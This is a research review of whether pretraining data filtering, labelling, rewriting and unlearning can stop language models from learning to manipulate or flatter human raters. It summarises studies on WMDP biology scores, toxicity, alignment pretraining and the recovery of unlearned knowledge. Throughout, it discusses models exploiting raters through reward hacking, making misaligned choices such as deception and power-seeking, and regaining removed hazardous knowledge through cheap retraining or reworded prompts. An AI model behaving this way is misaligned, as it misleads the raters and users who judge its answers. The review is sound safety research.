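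Both of these filters remove whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, because models can learn from fragments of text. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on. Rathi and Radford used models too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

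To label the tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one kind of content. They found 600 features that responded to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so it could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a small classifier that needs little compute. During pretraining, the model either receives a medical token without being trained to predict it, or receives a blank marker in its place.

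In tests on models with 521 million parameters, filtering individual tokens preserved more biology knowledge than filtering whole documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Token filtering could help with an honest article that contains one manipulative sentence, because the model could still learn from the rest. But a classifier would first have to find that sentence, and a misleading argument often depends on how several individually harmless sentences fit together.

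### What the filtered models no longer knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more science and instructions. Their strong filter removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. Their weak filter did the same for the web pages, but in the last 50 billion tokens it kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless. To train the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, the team repeated a little of the remaining text.

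The WMDP biology test offers four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a harder version in which the model sees each option separately, and the option it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

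| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, both filtered models scored about as well as guessing. When they could see the options, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps partly because the wording of the options still gave some answers away. When the researchers gave the weakly filtered and unfiltered models extra practice on multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points and the gap remained, so the filtered models were not simply worse at taking such tests.

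Filtering did little measurable harm to other abilities. With the strong filter, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 44.9% to 43.2%, though some of that drop may come from MMLU's biology questions. The tests were all short and used models without chat training, so they would not detect whether filtering made the models worse at conversation.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. They pretrained pairs of models on the same number of examples, filtering the data for one model in each pair. Filtering lowered accuracy on the weapons test from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. They chose a filtering threshold that caused no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge.

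Rathi and Radford gave their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, some chat training to test them on written answers as well as multiple choice. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did as well as the unfiltered model in unrelated subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged written answers to common health questions, models trained with token filtering scored about a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model, with one answering that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

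Written answers are closer than multiple choice to what raters see. Some of the medical answers were fluent but entirely false, which suggests that a model may make up answers about subjects it doesn't know. A persuasion filter would leave medical knowledge in place, but if it removed useful knowledge by mistake, the model might make up more answers.

Filtering also works on models that do not process human language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of the amino acid sequences that make up proteins. They tested four filters on the training data. The narrowest removed proteins of viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins, while their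 predictions for other proteins barely changed.

Developers also filter the training data of released models. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked that the filter had worked. Developers of biological models have said more about what they leave out. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins.

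### Larger models, larger gaps

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering still works on larger models by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal used about 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered model would need, and the model trained with document filtering used about 30 times as much. Both gaps were narrower for smaller models.

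A ratio of 7,000 does not make the filtered model 7,000 times worse, because prediction error falls slowly as computing grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the error $L$ depends on the amount of computing $C$ as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Using 7,000 times less computing would then raise the error by 56%, and using 30 times less would raise it by 19%.

Maiwald and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered protein models widened as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared each model's ranking of the effects of mutations with laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model and by 0.071 in a model trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, the two models improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. They also cite a July 2026 paper by Roland and others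 that reports a widening gap in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

The gap widens because a larger model learns more from the relevant data, which the filtered model lacks. Persuasion may not follow this pattern, since a larger model could also learn more from the letters, debates and reviews that a filter leaves in the training data. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse even for science, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are likely to have.

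### What later training brings back

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing biology by training the filtered models on the WMDP papers. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing biology.

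The researchers concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for such a run costs less than $100. Good data may be a bigger obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. But the data for viral proteins are public, and retraining the largest protein model on them restored its lost performance for $47 to $79.

These experiments simulate an attacker who retrains a model on the removed material. Rater exploitation involves no attacker, and the further training is the developer's own training on rater feedback. The effect of filtering therefore depends on whether that training can restore an ability without the removed text.

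Another experiment by Maiwald and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They took a model pretrained without viral proteins and trained it further on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its correlation with the laboratory rankings for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any such training. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed 33%. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead, so the filter still had an effect, but training on the task with permitted data recovered part of what the filter removed.

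Feedback training seems more like this than like reading Wikipedia, because the model practises winning approval, the task the removed text might have helped with. It may restore even more of the lost ability, since raters directly reward exploits that work, whereas the model in the protein experiment never received a score for a viral protein.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the last stage of pretraining, using versions of the biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten with errors. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Replacing true accounts of human weaknesses with false ones would probably run into similar problems.

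### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can also regain missing information without training if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. The models took a closed-book test, where they were given only the questions, and an open-book test, where they were also given the summaries. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book test. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics, stopped the filtered models from using the summaries. This protection failed once the researchers also retrained the models.

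Each question in the open-book test had to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so the test shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a passage, but not that it could use a description of a laboratory method to plan an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the dangerous passage could read it without the model's help.

In a conversation, however, users supply information about themselves. Suppose a tenant writes, "I've read that I only have two years to claim my deposit back, and it's been three. I suppose it's hopeless?" The message shows what the tenant believes, how confident they are and how they feel about it. The model can agree with the mistake just by repeating it. Filtering the pretraining data cannot remove the information in the message, and a model that ignored that information would give poor advice.

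Longer conversations reveal more. Suppose half of all users would reward a comforting falsehood and half would mark it down. Suppose also that each message contains some clue that is three times as common among users who want comfort. If the clues are independent, then after $n$ messages

$$P(\text{wants comfort} \mid n \text{ clues}) = \frac{3^n}{3^n + 1}.$$

The probability is 75% after one message, 90% after two and 96% after three. The model has to learn what the clues mean, but it can learn this from ratings, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did.

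This matters less with hired raters, since the prompt usually contains no evidence about them. Filtering has the best chance of helping there, and less chance when users rate their own conversations.

Web search and memory add to what the prompt contains. A chatbot that can search the web can read about anchoring or flattery even if its pretraining data never mentioned them, though it would need some reason to look. It could also learn from stored notes on past conversations which kinds of answer a particular user likes.

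### Whether persuasion meets the same conditions

Filtering's successes with hazardous science seem to depend on four conditions: the target knowledge has a distinctive vocabulary, relatively few documents teach it, its facts are hard to work out from other text, and researchers agree on a test for it. None of these experiments involved persuasion, so any judgment about how well it meets these conditions is an inference.

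Vocabulary made the biology filter possible, since two terms from a list were enough to flag a document. It may also have helped filtered models learn which questions to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused them about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests noticeably more often. They think the model was distinguishing words it had been trained on from words it had not, and they expect this to fail for toxic text, whose words also appear in harmless text.

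Manipulation, like toxic text, is hard to identify from wording alone. The same sentence, "After that the claim lapses", is misleading if the time limit is wrong and helpful if it is right. Manipulation manuals, research on bias and material on raters have recognisable vocabularies, but most persuasive writing does not.

Because few documents teach dangerous biology, O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) could remove far more than they needed to and still keep over 90% of their data. In the protein study's tests on models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the sequences and achieved nearly two thirds of the effect of the broadest, which removed 4.8%. This suggests that such knowledge can be concentrated in a small share of the data. Persuasive writing is spread across far more of the web. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts from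 a small set of documents but not on tendencies such as toxicity.

Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels to test how much labelling mistakes matter. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing far more text could compensate, if the model was large enough to learn everything else from what remained, but this made the models worse in all areas. Labels for manipulation would probably be less accurate than labels for medicine.

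Facts about a particular virus are hard to infer from other text because general reading doesn't reveal the results of laboratory experiments. Filtering has less effect when a model can learn the same thing from related data. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering reduced their larger models' ability to predict how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than their ability to predict how mutations affect a protein's stability. They think that what models learn from non-viral proteins may help more with some kinds of prediction than with others.

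Persuasion is probably more like stability than fitness, because a model can already learn much of what people like to hear from ordinary writing. Some findings would be harder to infer, such as the exact size of a bias in a particular experiment, but a model hardly needs those to write a confident wrong answer.

The WMDP questions gave researchers a shared test that a computer can score with little effort, so they could compare many filters and attacks. For persuasion, a quiz would not be enough, and researchers would have to measure how often people approve a model's wrong answers after feedback training.

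That measure is affordable, at least for a single comparison. Suppose raters approve 65% of the unfiltered model's wrong answers and 60% of the filtered model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.65 \times 0.35 + 0.60 \times 0.40)}{(0.65 - 0.60)^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

judgements per model. At three minutes each, that is about 73 hours of work per model, or somewhat more in practice, since judgements by the same person are not independent. This is cheap compared with the $476,000 computing contract that covered the pretraining runs in O'Brien and colleagues' study. The difficulty is in developing the filter, because every new version would need another round of pretraining, feedback training and human judgement.

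Material on raters comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It fails only the condition that its facts be hard to work out from other sources, since a model can infer many of them from the ratings. A quiz on rating guidelines could at least show whether a filter had removed the facts. Chen and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a similar filter that would remove AI research papers describing effective strategies for deception or for gaming a reward.

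## How filtering has worked for unwanted behaviour

Researchers have also filtered training text to change how models behave, usually to make them less toxic or less willing to help with harmful requests. These filters have worked less well than filters that remove text about dangerous biology, and in some tests they made the models worse.

### Leaving out harmful web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of the data. They then gave every model similar chat training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After this, all the models refused nearly every such request. Because even harmless further training can undo a model's tendency to refuse, the researchers trained the models a little more on school mathematics problems and tested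 them again.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training. From the third row on, each version adds something to the one above it.

| Pretraining data | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages, unedited | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues, based on pages scored 4 or 5, in which an assistant refuses | 25.1% |
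| Plus essays on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers inside harmful text | about 8% |

Deletion alone made the models about five points worse, and every method that improved on the unedited data added text or labels. Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe pages had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the safest pages also cover fewer subjects, and the gap could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

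The test also differs from rater exploitation because it involves harmful requests, which a model has to recognise in order to refuse. A rater comparing two answers about tenancy law has made no harmful request, so the model has nothing to refuse.

The effect of a safety intervention also depends on when in pretraining it starts. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the data the same and started the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. The later starts often gave the most robust models with ordinary text generation, but starting at the outset worked better when the generation method also took safety into account. A single trial of a persuasion filter could therefore give a misleading result because the filter started at the wrong time.

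### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse of filtering in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100.

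| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but with every treatment, the model trained on it was less toxic than the clean model. One treatment, steering, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with toxicity and pushes the activity the other way. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between weak steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and its predictions worsened less. With more than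 10% 4chan text, the benefit under steering shrank.

Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for toxicity and $v_j$ the direction for some other concept, both of length one, then steering by an amount $a$ along $v_i$ also moves the other concept by

$$a\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

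If a model's representation of toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with that of another concept, pushing toxicity down by ten units moves the other concept by eight. In a tiny model that represented 12 features in four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added more examples of it. They infer that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with fewer side effects. In their larger models, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxic text slightly better after pretraining on 4chan.

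The same could be true of manipulation, in which case filtering out manipulative text would make manipulation harder to suppress later. But in both papers, the later treatment discouraged the unwanted behaviour. Neither paper tested later training that rewarded it, which is the case that matters most here because exploited raters reward manipulation. A distinct concept of manipulation might make the behaviour easier to reduce when developers penalise it, but also easier to reinforce when raters unknowingly reward it.

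### The hypothesis about facts and tendencies

These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering out dangerous biology knowledge. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works on precise facts from a small set of documents but not on tendencies. A model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to go along with harmful requests.

They also tested it on two chat models from Maini and colleagues, one pretrained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They tried to make both models comply with harmful requests, with and without several added defences. Training on 3,900 examples of compliance worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. Filling the prompt with such examples worked substantially better on the filtered model. By contrast, their own filtered biology models had withstood far longer retraining.

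The test results are consistent with the hypothesis but cannot establish it. The biology models were about four times larger, the filters targeted different things, and one set of tests measured knowledge while the other measured compliance with requests. O'Brien and colleagues also warn against assuming that results from such small models extend to large ones.

There is also some evidence that filtering fine-tuning data can reduce an unwanted tendency. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that predicts which training examples will make a model misaligned (inclined to act against its developers' or users' interests) and removes them. On ordinary chat data, the method led to the smallest increase in misalignment of any method tested in three of four models, and tied for the smallest in the fourth. In automated audits of GPT-4.1, training on the filtered data raised the misalignment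 score by 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the unfiltered data. Training on a random half of the examples raised it by 0.21, so having less data does not explain the improvement.

This filter chose examples by their predicted effect on behaviour. Choosing them by visible content can fail, as *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found with synthetic records of AI agents at work. Removing the harmful actions from the records left the trained models just as misaligned, but generating harmless records from the start reduced misalignment. The paper attributes this to a disposition that the model writing the records passes on even through their harmless parts. If human writing works similarly, cutting the manipulative sentences from an article could leave much of their influence in place.

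### Changing how text portrays AI systems

A model may also pick up tendencies from training text about AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. For one model, they used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, replacing 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For two others, they kept the original text and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

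The researchers then tested the models on thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action, on subjects that included deception, sycophancy and seeking power. They ran the tests before and after further training, which was the same for every model. In that training, the models imitated example conversations and then learned from roughly 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

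| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices, after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 13% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points, but only four points of that reduction remained after later training. Adding examples of good behaviour lowered the rate much more, and 22 points of that reduction remained. Combining the two did not improve on the good examples alone. After later training, the model with both the filter and the good examples made misaligned choices 16% of the time, compared with 13% for the model with only the good examples.

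The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with toxicity, early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to train away. But models given such text only towards the end of pretraining made misaligned choices about 45% of the time after later training, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model.

The advantage of filtering in the base models may be partly an artefact of the test. The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model scored close to that and favoured one answer position more than the other models did, so some of its misaligned choices may have been guesses. The benefit of adding good examples is too large to explain this way. It also appeared on 1,503 questions that the synthetic documents did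 not cover, where the base model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%.

The documents that worked resembled the tests. They described AI systems in similar high-stakes situations and explained their choices. Classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion were much less effective. Tice and colleagues think similarity to the tests may be the main reason for the difference, although the novels also contained far less about AI per page.

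Many of the synthetic documents in this experiment described an AI system considering a misaligned action and then choosing an aligned one instead. The model therefore had plenty of information about how to misbehave, but it did so less often. The way training text shows an assistant behaving can affect the model's behaviour even when the model loses no knowledge, which changes what the proposal should aim at.

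It is much less clear whether such a tendency would survive feedback training that rewards misleading answers, because the later training in this experiment did not reward misaligned choices. The researchers also tested whether their good examples would stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data, and did not find that the examples helped.

### How honest arguments can make a model pushier

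Chatbots can also become more inclined to persuade after training on text that contains no manipulation. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba chatbot, on about 1,000 arguments for claims on harmless topics. They had first removed every argument designed to deceive. They then simulated users who doubted a claim, gave the chatbot no instruction to persuade them, and had another model judge whether it tried to.

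| Kind of claim | Attempts before training | Attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial subjects | 78% | 77% |

The original chatbot usually acknowledged several views, but after training it often took a side and argued for it. It probably learned this directly from the training examples, because each one paired a claim with an argument for it. The 4% is only four claims if the benchmark's 600 claims divide evenly among its six categories, but the rise for conspiracy theories is substantial.

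Chang and colleagues tried to increase the original chatbot's persuasion attempts by steering its internal activity. They used directions associated with evil, sycophancy and making things up, and one built from examples of persuasion. None reliably increased persuasion attempts, and several slightly reduced them. This suggests that persuasion differs from toxicity, which Li and colleagues could suppress by steering. If persuasion has no single direction inside the model, leaving manipulative text in the training data may not give developers an easy way to control it. But steering might still reduce persuasion, even though it didn't reliably increase it here.

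The study covers one chatbot and one set of arguments, and it measured attempts to persuade but not whether they would have convinced anyone. It also added text to a finished model, so it cannot show what removing text before pretraining would do. But it suggests that a filter for manipulation could miss an important source of the tendency, because it would let honest one-sided arguments through.

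### What the evidence predicts for a persuasion filter

Rater exploitation has a knowledge part (facts about raters, and skill at writing wrong answers they will accept) and a tendency part.

If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a filter should remove precise facts, such as the contents of rating guidelines or the size of a bias in a psychology experiment. It should have little effect on the tendency to exploit raters, because skill at arguing is neither precise nor confined to a few documents. The most likely result is a model that does worse on a quiz about manipulation, while raters approve about as many of its wrong answers as before.

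The results on refusals and toxicity suggest that filtering would lead to a worse outcome where developers train against exploitation. For example, if a developer adds a grader that penalises flattery, a model that has hardly seen flattery might learn more slowly what to avoid, or learn to avoid only a few phrases. Where raters approve of flattery and no grader penalises it, these results do not predict whether filtering would help or harm.

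*Alignment Pretraining* suggests targeting text about AI systems, whereas most of the text that a persuasion filter would delete shows people persuading other people. If models learn how to behave from descriptions of AI systems, it might do more good to add documents in which an assistant gives a correct but unwelcome answer, and admits uncertainty to a rater who would have preferred confidence.

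The selection formula gives a rough idea of how much this could achieve. Filtering reduced misaligned choices in the base models from 45% to 31%, which cuts the odds by a factor of 1.8. The good examples reduced them from 45% to 9%, which cuts the odds by a factor of about eight. Suppose the odds of an exploit that starts out in 1% of answers were cut by the same factors. As before, $D$ is the exploit's rating advantage and $\beta$ is the penalty for drifting from the old model.

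| $D/\beta$ | Final rate, no change | Final rate, odds cut 1.8-fold | Final rate, odds cut eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 80% | 69% | 34% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 97% |

Changing how AI is portrayed helps noticeably when the exploit earns moderately higher ratings, but hardly at all when it earns much higher ones. The reductions used in the table come from a multiple-choice test of quite different behaviour, so the table illustrates the sizes involved and is not a forecast.

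Testing filtered and unfiltered models before and after feedback training could separate these possibilities. If the models differ before training but not after, the filter changed only a starting tendency that training then overrode. If raters still catch more of the filtered model's wrong answers than the unfiltered model's after training, the filter probably weakened a skill that training could not restore.

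### Deleting, labelling or rewriting the same documents

Developers can label or rewrite a manipulative document instead of deleting it. Suppose a sales manual advises, "Tell the customer the offer ends tonight, even if it doesn't." A labelled version would keep the sentence and add a marker for unsafe content. A rewritten version might read, "Some salespeople pretend that an offer ends tonight, so that customers won't have time to compare prices."

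Only deletion removes the knowledge. The rewritten sentence takes a different attitude towards the trick, but explains it more clearly than the original because it includes the reason the trick works. If exploitation mainly depends on facts about human weakness, rewriting the manual would not help and could make matters worse. Rewriting might help more than deletion if exploitation depends instead on tendencies that models pick up from how text presents such tricks.

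Maini and colleagues provide the closest comparison. Adding rewritten pages to the safe-only data lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 43.8% to 33.6%. Some of the improvement may have come from restoring subject matter that filtering had removed, regardless of its tone. The rewriting also changed pages drastically. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

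Such thorough rewriting could also affect skill. It would turn an editorial that demonstrates how to argue a case into a lesson that describes the argument, leaving the model with more facts about persuasion and fewer examples to imitate. This might reduce exploitation even though the facts remain, because most of the documented exploits seem to depend on the kind of skill that a model learns from examples. Nobody has tested this, and, like deletion, the rewriting would also remove many of the best examples of honest argument.

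To label harmful passages, Maini and colleagues scattered a marker through them during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Introducing the marker only in later training was much less effective. After the models were trained on mathematics, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8% when the marker had been there since pretraining.

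Li and colleagues' comparisons include two older methods that label each piece of training text with a toxicity score or a short description, then ask the model to continue text labelled as non-toxic. These methods lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 on one test, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on another.

Confident wrong answers would be the hardest to label, because a classifier cannot recognise them from their wording alone. A model could learn to avoid the style of a sales manual and still give the confident two-year answer. Feedback training might even favour misleading answers that look least like the labelled text, because the procedure would block those that resemble it.

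All three methods rely on a classifier, so they miss the same documents, but they differ in how they treat documents it flags by mistake. If the classifier mistakes a bank's fraud warning for a fraudster's script, deletion removes the warning, while rewriting would keep much of its content, though in the rewriting model's words and with any errors it introduced. Rewriting also takes far more computing than deletion, since a language model has to write every replacement. Maini and colleagues generated over 100 billion tokens this way, using a model with eight billion parameters to produce training data for one with 1.7 billion.

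## Unlearning and confining knowledge inside the model

Filtering, labelling and rewriting all change the text before pretraining, whereas unlearning usually needs only a small amount of extra training on a finished model. Most unlearning research concerns dangerous facts, but two papers from September 2026 report attempts to unlearn behaviours much closer to rater exploitation.

### Examples to forget and examples to keep

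The developer first collects a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Training then reduces a loss that combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. A simple version, known as gradient difference, reverses the pretraining objective on the forget set, so the model learns to give the correct next token less probability. It keeps the usual pretraining objective on the retain set.

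The forget set can be small because unlearning is supposed to generalise from a sample, whereas a filter has to find nearly every relevant document. This would suit persuasion, because persuasive writing is too widespread for a filter to catch it all.

The retain set is harder to choose. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the weapons-knowledge test, used scientific papers on dangerous biology as one of its forget sets. It also prepared retain sets on the same subjects, but general Wikipedia text worked better because text too similar to the forget set retaught the model the removed knowledge. Someone removing knowledge of manipulation from a model would most want to keep honest persuasion, such as cover letters and well-argued essays, but those texts are also the most likely to reteach manipulation.

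### Pushing the model's activity towards noise

The best-known method for hazardous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which dates from 2024. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) set out its loss in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Averaged over tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u\big\|^2}_{\text{forget text}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\big\|^2}_{\text{retain text}}.$$

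Here $M(t)$ is the model's internal activity at token $t$ in one layer, as a list of numbers. The vector $u$ points in a random direction, fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets how far the target lies along it. Training pushes the activity on forget text towards $c\,u$ whatever the text is about, so the later layers receive noise. It also keeps the activity on retain text close to its original value.

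Łucki and colleagues found that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords, and that once a prompt contains a dangerous concept, the model's internal activity stays distorted for every token that follows. Persuasive writing has few keywords that could trigger this distortion.

The formula also shows what happens when the same passage could belong in either set. Suppose the sentence "After that the claim lapses" appears equally often in misleading letters and honest ones, and produces the same activity in both. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

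$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{c\,u + \alpha M_{\text{old}}}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the activity moves halfway to noise, and with $\alpha = 99$ it moves 1% of the way. In both cases, the activity is disrupted as much for the honest letter as for the misleading one. The surrounding text would normally help the model tell the letters apart, but when they differ only in whether the time limit is right, RMU can separate them only if the model's activity already reflects that difference.

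*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing a model's activity without regard to which features they affect. This is a problem when wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap.

Circuit breaking, also from 2024, is closely related to RMU. It turns the model's activity on unwanted text at right angles to what it was before, whereas RMU pushes that activity towards a fixed random target. The later layers then no longer receive the pattern they had learned to use. Circuit breaking also keeps the activity on ordinary text unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues combined this method with filtering.

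### How quickly removed knowledge returns

Łucki and colleagues tested RMU on the chatbot Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell by only one point. They then trained the model on ten examples from the retain set, which by definition contained none of the removed material.

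| Treatment | Biology accuracy after treatment | After ten retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Training to refuse | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Negative preference optimisation trains a model to make selected answers less likely. The last row is ordinary safety training, which isn't expected to remove knowledge, yet the RMU model recovered more accuracy than that model did after training on ten harmless examples. Ten such examples cannot teach a model dangerous biology, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning. In another test, the researchers left the weights unchanged and removed the directions that unlearning had added to the model's activity, which raised accuracy to 64.7%.

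Even changing the prompt could bring back some unlearned knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that rephrasing a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on unlearning tests more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance.

A model could also recover unlearned facts if the retraining data contain clues to them. Deeb and Roger (2024) ruled this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrained it on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. For facts learned in pretraining, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, with all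 three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU.

If persuasion behaves the same way, rewarding a model for one kind of exploit could bring back others that no rater has yet rewarded. Deeb and Roger point out that the test needs independent facts, and that a skill such as coding is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about each other. Persuasion is also hard to divide this way, so the test cannot settle whether the other exploits would return.

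Two of the three methods worked much more durably on random birthdays that the model had learned in a separate round of training, with a recovery rate below 35%. Knowledge acquired late may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, although the evidence comes from one artificial dataset.

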